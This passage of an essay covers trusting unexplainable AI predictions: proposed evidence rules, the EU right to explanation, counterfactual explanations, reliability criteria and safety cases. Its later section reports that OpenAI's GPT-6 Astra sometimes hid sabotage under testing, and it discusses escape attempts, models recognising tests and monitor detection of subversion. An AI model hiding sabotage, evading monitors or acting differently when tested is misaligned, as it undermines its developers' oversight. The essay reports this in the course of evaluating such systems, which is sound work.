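Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would use the hearsay rule instead. Witnesses generally can't testify to what another person told them outside court, but no rule clearly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. According to the abstract in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), Bellin proposes counting AI statements as hearsay and letting the existing exceptions determine which ones courts should admit. The committee had considered hearsay a poor fit because its usual remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination. Some exceptions would also make little sense for a model. For instance, courts admit certain statements that could cost the speaker money, because people seldom say such things unless they are true. But Bellin's proposal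 would at least stop the officer from giving that testimony, and it wouldn't require a new test of reliability.

The committee held panels on the redraft in Boston on 15 October 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the panellists had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. The redraft borrows its definition from a federal statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That definition arguably covers a lot of ordinary software.

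Overley (2026) reported on 3 November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules. Rule 707 is still only a proposal, and the committee agreed that it would have to publish the redraft for comment again before going ahead. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Until then, judges have to use the existing rules.

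Ontario may act sooner. Proposed rules for civil cases are awaiting the provincial attorney general's approval, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), written by a member of the subcommittee that worked on them. The rules would require parties to disclose which AI system they used, what prompts they gave it and how its developers trained it. Judges would still decide whether the output is reliable. Disclosure would give the other side something to investigate, though it wouldn't make a neural network understandable.

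### A right to an explanation in Europe

Many automated decisions never come before a jury. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. When she asked how the firm had reached this result, it gave her little useful information and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

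The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that this is a right to an explanation. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form she can understand. The Court linked this requirement to her right under the regulation to express her view and contest the decision, which she can't do effectively without knowing what it was based on.

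Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough, because an ordinary person would learn nothing from it. The Court suggested that a firm might meet its duty by telling the customer how far different data about her would have changed the result. It also ruled that a firm can't simply refuse to disclose information by claiming it is a trade secret. The firm must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

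The ruling doesn't forbid opaque models. A firm can find out how changing the data would have changed the result even if its engineers don't understand the model. But the firm has to describe what it "actually applied", and a post hoc explanation that approximates the model might not do that.

The right covers decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court had already held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. This makes it harder for a company to avoid the right by having an employee approve each score.

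Article 86 of the AI Act covers more situations, because it can apply even when a person made the final decision. It applies when somebody uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess credit or eligibility for public benefits, to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision from the organisation that used the system, not its developer. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

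It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. Most of the Act, including Article 86, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, as the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so on a literal reading it already applies. However, it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and a company could argue that this classification has no effect until December 2027. Someone who wants an explanation now would do better to rely on the data protection regulation, if it covers their case.

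### Grounds a person can contest

A person who knows only his score and the model's success rate can object only that he is an exception, and everyone else with that score can make the same objection. Teachers in Houston had this problem. The school district rated them with a company's secret formula, which estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and used low ratings as a ground for dismissal. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go ahead because they had no meaningful way to check that the company had calculated their scores correctly.

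Counterfactual explanations can help people find mistakes in their records. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed them in 2017 as a way to explain decisions without opening the black box. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it, or change their behaviour to get a better result next time. Suppose a lender requires 60 points, and an applicant has 52. Any of these changes would have got her the loan:

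| Change in her record | Points gained | How she could use it |
|---|---|---|
| €4,000 more income a year | 8 | Earn more and apply again |
| No missed payment instead of one | 10 | Correct the record if she never missed one |
| A different postcode | 9 | Argue that postcodes shouldn't count |

All three statements are true, but a lender that has to give only one can choose which one. If it mentions only her income, she won't learn that her file contains someone else's missed payment. Solon Barocas and co-authors warned in 2020 that this choice gives the decision-maker a good deal of power over what people find out. An applicant is better off with several counterfactuals and a copy of the data the lender used.

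Counterfactual explanations cover only facts that the model takes into account, however many of them a person receives. If a woman missed a payment because she was in hospital, and the model has no input for illness, no counterfactual will include her illness. She needs a person who can hear her explanation and has the authority to overrule the score.

A counterfactual also doesn't show that the model is right to treat a fact as it does. "With €4,000 more income you would have got the loan" describes the model, and would be true even if income had nothing to do with repayment. Checking whether the model is right means comparing its predictions with outcomes across many borrowers. A single applicant can't do this, and can only ask whether an independent body has. If the lender retrains the model, the counterfactual may be out of date by the time she has earned the extra money.

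Some facts can't be changed, but people can still use them to contest a decision. Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin estimated in 2018 that age accounts for about 60% of the variation in COMPAS's scores for violent reoffending. Telling a 19-year-old that he would have been rated low risk at 40 gives him no useful advice. But many judges treat youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are less to blame for acting on impulse. A judge who sees only "high risk" may give him a longer sentence because he is young, without knowing it. If his lawyer knows how much age contributed to the score, the lawyer can point this out before sentencing.

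## Criteria for relying on a prediction nobody can explain

Hospitals, courts and companies have to decide whether to use a model before any defendant or loan applicant can contest its score. Philosophers, engineers and AI developers have proposed several standards for that decision. These require broader evidence that the model is reliable, a moral defence of its results, a suitable role for it in the decision, or a detailed argument that the whole system is safe. None requires anyone to explain the model's individual answers.

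### More evidence than an accuracy score

Durán calls the evidence for an algorithm's reliability "reliability indicators" and divides it into technical, scientific and social types.

Besides accuracy, the technical indicators include how the developers collected their data, how the program handles errors and whether it works on unfamiliar cases. Durán's example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers hadn't tested the software thoroughly. The error messages were cryptic, the operators hadn't learned how to respond to them, and the machine had no backup to stop a software fault from harming a patient. A machine like this could give the right dose in 99.9% of treatments, so someone who looked only at its accuracy might never check the error messages.

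The scientific indicators concern whether the algorithm fits what experts know about its subject. Suppose a developer defines "health" as having normal measurements. A community that considers blood transfusions harmful would count anyone who has had one as unhealthy, whatever their measurements. The program would apply the developer's definition to everybody, so it could predict "health" almost perfectly but measure something that many patients don't mean by the word. The network that supposedly recognised criminals' faces also fails this test.

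The social indicators are signs that other people have examined the algorithm, for example by repeating its results or debating its merits. The University of Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis model was this kind of examination, while the model's earlier popularity with hospitals was much weaker evidence.

Ferrario and colleagues apply the indicators to the doctor and the model together, because patients receive their joint answer. They add staff training, incident reports, audits and a named person accountable for the outcomes. They also want developers to tell users about updates, because a new version may not have the weak spots a doctor has learned to expect. One of their main indicators is whether the pair does better than either would alone. It can't be the only one, because a doctor who is right 55% of the time and a model that is right 60% of the time would pass if they reached 65%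 together, while a perfect model would fail because no doctor could improve on it.

Durán doesn't say how to weigh the indicators, and accepts that this is a gap. A hospital might find that a model is accurate but badly documented, and that specialists disagree about it. The indicators are a good list of things to investigate, but they don't determine whether the hospital should buy the model, and a company selling one could emphasise whichever indicators suit it.

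### Defending the results

Babic and colleagues hold that people can trust an unexplained model if it is reliable and justifiable. A model is justifiable, on their account, if there is a good enough ethical case for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. People have to make that case themselves, because facts about patients don't determine which ethical principle to rank them by.

In one example, a clinic can't treat everyone during a flu outbreak. It says it treats the sickest first, but it refuses Black patients four times as often as white patients. Checking the clinic's claim means finding out whether the white patients are really sicker or the clinic is missing illness in Black patients.

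Suppose 1,000 Black patients and 1,000 white patients ask for treatment, and the clinic refuses 400 of the Black patients and 100 of the white ones. Doctors then re-examine everyone it refused. If 120 of the Black patients but only 5 of the white patients were as sick as the people it treated, the clinic is breaking its own rule. If hardly anyone it refused was that sick, the clinic followed its rule, and people have to argue about whether a rule that refuses four times as many Black patients is still right. Neither the re-examination nor the argument requires knowing how the model works.

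The clinic also can't justify its decisions just by evening out the totals. Babic and colleagues imagine that the clinic notices the imbalance and switches to treating the poorest patients, most of whom are Black. The two groups might then receive equal numbers of treatments, but the clinic would still have to defend changing the rule halfway through.

Rules about what may influence a decision are harder to check than rules about its results. Babic and colleagues accept that a society may decide that race should never affect who gets a kidney, whatever the consequences. An auditor could change the race in a patient's record and see whether the patient's place in the queue changes. But the model could infer race from a postcode or a list of previous hospitals, and the auditor might not discover this without knowing something about how the model works. Their proposal therefore removes less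 of the need for explanation than it appears to.

They don't think every prediction needs a justification. It would make no sense to demand one for each trade by an automated stock-trading system, but a patient who is refused scarce treatment may have a right to one. For cases in between, they suggest giving a justification to people who apply for one. Having to justify decisions limits the power of those who make them and gives society a chance to reconsider its rules. It can also show respect for the person who loses out. Babic and colleagues warn, though, that an institution might offer justifications merely to placate people.

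### Giving the model a different job

Buijsman argues from experiments like those with hotel reviews and recruiters that we can learn little about final outcomes from a model's accuracy. People adjust poorly to how accurate a model is. In an experiment by Yin and co-authors, participants who had heard that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and those who had heard that it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time.

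In another study, 758 management consultants did two kinds of work, some with GPT-4 and some without. Those with GPT-4 did 40% better at developing new products but 23% worse on business problems where GPT-4 lacked context. On those problems, consultants who had taken a short training session before using GPT-4 did 29% worse than those working alone, compared with 16% worse for those who used it without training.

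Many organisations have a supervisor check the model's outputs for errors. Suppose a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases. The supervisor corrects 40% of them, leaving 300, but she also overrules the model in 5% of the 9,500 cases it got right, which adds 475 errors. The total is then 775, more than the model would have made alone. She improves the results only if she wrongly overrules the model in fewer than 200 of those 9,500 cases, or about 2%, which is hard to do if she sees only its verdict.

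Supervisors who only check outputs don't meet Buijsman's demand. Even when the model is right, they can't explain the decision to the person it affects, and when it is wrong, they can't tell its developers what to fix. He recommends avoiding models whose output is nearly the same as the final decision, and gives three examples of better roles:

- A sepsis tool built by Zhang and co-authors suggests possible diagnoses and useful tests, and doesn't say whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor decides from the test results, which she understands.
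- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one model read each X-ray independently, replacing the usual two radiologists. Either could send the woman for further tests. The change saved a lot of work and caught a larger share of cancers.
- A health insurer's model approves claims with high scores. An employee examines all the others without AI help, so the model never rejects anyone.

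These are clear improvements, but a model in such a role can still do harm through what it leaves out. If the sepsis tool doesn't suggest the test that would have revealed an infection, the doctor may never order it. She could then explain her decision entirely by the tests she ran, even though the model's omission caused the mistake. If the radiologist in the screening trial misses a tumour, a woman's life may depend on the model catching it. The insurer tells employees that the remaining claims are complicated, but an employee who knows how the system works may still suspect that something is wrong with those claims.

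Buijsman accepts that if patients do better with an opaque model, nobody can object to its use on the basis of outcomes. A hospital that wants to use one as more than a source of suggestions should therefore test the doctor and the model together, in the roles they would have in practice. Buijsman would still want people to be able to get explanations of decisions about them, for reasons of autonomy and fairness.

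### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power don't usually ask whether one component is accurate. They write a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It consists of a main claim about a stated use, smaller claims that are supposed to establish it, and evidence for each of them. If a hospital wanted to claim that its chest-pain model could safely send patients home at night, its case might include these:

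| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 501 "safe" verdicts are wrong | Staff followed up 1,500 cleared patients and found no heart attacks |
| New patients are like those in the test | Staff compare ages, illnesses and test results every month |
| The model receives the right data | An auditor checks a sample of records |
| Staff will notice if the model gets worse | A nurse telephones each cleared patient a month later |

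Writing the argument down makes gaps easier to find. All four claims could be true even if the model often missed heart attacks in patients with diabetes, because the 1,500 follow-ups might include few of these patients. A critic could insist on a fifth claim about such groups before the hospital starts using the model.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea of a safety case to the most capable AI systems. Their developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A system is safe enough if it poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

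On 28 September 2026, the day it announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for successful actions. It called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and admitted that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

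Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI's guidelines require a second team member to write a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case and estimates the risk independently. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block a run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

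The dissent is probably the best of these ideas, because people who have to argue that their own project is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. But all the reviewers Bu names work for OpenAI, which loses money when a run stops.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wrote that the full list would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI implemented it. He doubted that it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worried that lists of risks can omit dangers nobody has thought of. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it. If a safeguard stops 99 of every 100 escape attempts, a log of successful escapes would contain only about one entry for every 100 attempts.

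By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage, from research to internal use and then to release. It had also let in some outsiders. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, which is sending a team of six for four months. Apollo will assess four claims:

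- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Anyone monitoring a model could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The claim about detection supports the others, because a log with no attempts is good evidence only if an attempt would have shown up there. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes hide sabotage when testers push it to. Apollo will publish its conclusions and say which questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

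Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

### When accuracy can carry most of the weight

The four proposals set different conditions for relying on the same model. Suppose the chest-pain model has done well in outside tests and now sends patients home without a doctor's review. Durán's indicators could justify believing its predictions. Babic and colleagues would also ask who bears the harm from its mistakes, and whether the hospital can defend that distribution of harm. Buijsman would object to letting the model make the decision unless patients clearly did better. A safety case could support letting it decide, but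 would have to show that the staff, the records and the follow-up calls also worked, and its conclusion would apply only to this use at this hospital.

All four ask for a good deal besides accuracy. How much more a decision-maker needs depends on the situation, and a record of accurate predictions comes closest to being enough when:

- someone other than the developer has tested the model on cases like the ones it will meet
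- there were enough test cases to detect errors as rare as the stakes require
- people soon find out whether each prediction was right
- acting on a prediction doesn't change whether it comes true
- the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use
- people can undo the effects of an error
- nobody has a claim to be given reasons.

The table applies these conditions to a hurricane model, a score such as COMPAS, and a language model that reads a program's code and reports that it has no serious security flaw.

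| Condition | Hurricane track forecast | Recidivism score at sentencing | AI verdict that software is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests on similar cases | Yes, every season | Partly; results from one state may not hold in another | Partly; new programs may have new kinds of flaw |
| Enough cases for the stakes | Yes for ordinary storms, no for record-breaking ones | Enough to show that accuracy is modest | Rarely, if a flaw could kill people |
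| Outcomes soon observed | Yes, within days | No; it takes years, and prison hides what would have happened | No; a flaw can go unnoticed for years |
| Prediction doesn't alter the outcome | Yes | No; a prison sentence affects later behaviour | Partly; the flaw stays, but people may stop looking for it |
| Same behaviour in tests and use | Yes | Yes, if it is a fixed formula | Uncertain |
| Errors reversible | Until the storm arrives | No; nobody can give back years in prison | Only before someone exploits the flaw |
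| Nobody owed reasons | Mostly | No; the defendant is | Usually, if the verdict only guides the owner's own repairs |

The hurricane forecast does well on nearly all the criteria, although forecasters still compare it with physical models. The recidivism score fails the criteria that matter most to a defendant, and better accuracy would not fix any of those failures.

The software verdict is the hardest to assess. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs have a serious flaw, and the model clears 855 of the 900 sound programs but also clears 20 of the flawed ones. About 2.3% of the programs it clears (20 of 875) are flawed, which may be acceptable for a photo album app but not for an insulin pump. If users discover only 5 of those 20 flaws in the first year, the error rate will appear to be only 0.6%.

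A tester can better estimate what share of flaws the model catches by planting flaws in sound programs and counting how many it finds, though planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones. Sometimes the model can also write a formal proof that a program never does some specified thing. A small, well-understood program can check the proof, so the owner doesn't need to trust the model's verdict or know how it found the proof, provided the owner specified the right thing.

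### Where the list is open to dispute

Not every condition is necessary. If the hospital wrongly sends a patient home, the patient may die, but the cardiologist's mistakes are just as permanent. When errors are irreversible, the hospital needs more and better tests before it relies on a model, but it would be wrong to reject a model for that reason alone if it would save lives. London could fairly add that many useful drugs would fail a list like this one.

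The list also doesn't cover what a court would use instead of the score. A judge who predicts from experience that a man is dangerous usually has no measured error rate, and may be less accurate than the score. A court that rejects the score for failing these conditions therefore can't assume that the judge's prediction is better. It has to compare the two, or base the sentence on something other than a prediction.

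The condition about reasons is the most disputed. Buijsman traces the case for accuracy to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, which holds that a trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. Someone who accepts this could drop the condition for any model that gets enough cases right. Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie reply that defendants should be able to present evidence on their own behalf even when the court would reach the right result without it.

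It is also unclear who is owed reasons. People ordered to leave their homes before a hurricane could reasonably ask why. An official can tell them that the storm will probably flood their street and how often such forecasts have been right, although she can't explain how the model produced this one. That seems good enough for an evacuation, but a defendant told only what a model predicted and how often it has been right would have little to contest.

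There is a good case for an eighth condition, that nobody is trying to fool the model. Weather forecasting meets it, but a defendant may shade his answers to a questionnaire, and an attacker with access to the software-checking model can rewrite malicious code until the model clears it. The model's average error rate would not apply to that program, because the attacker chose it knowing that the model misclassifies it.

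Some conditions may be impossible to confirm from test results alone, as the COVID-19 networks and language models that recognise tests both suggest.
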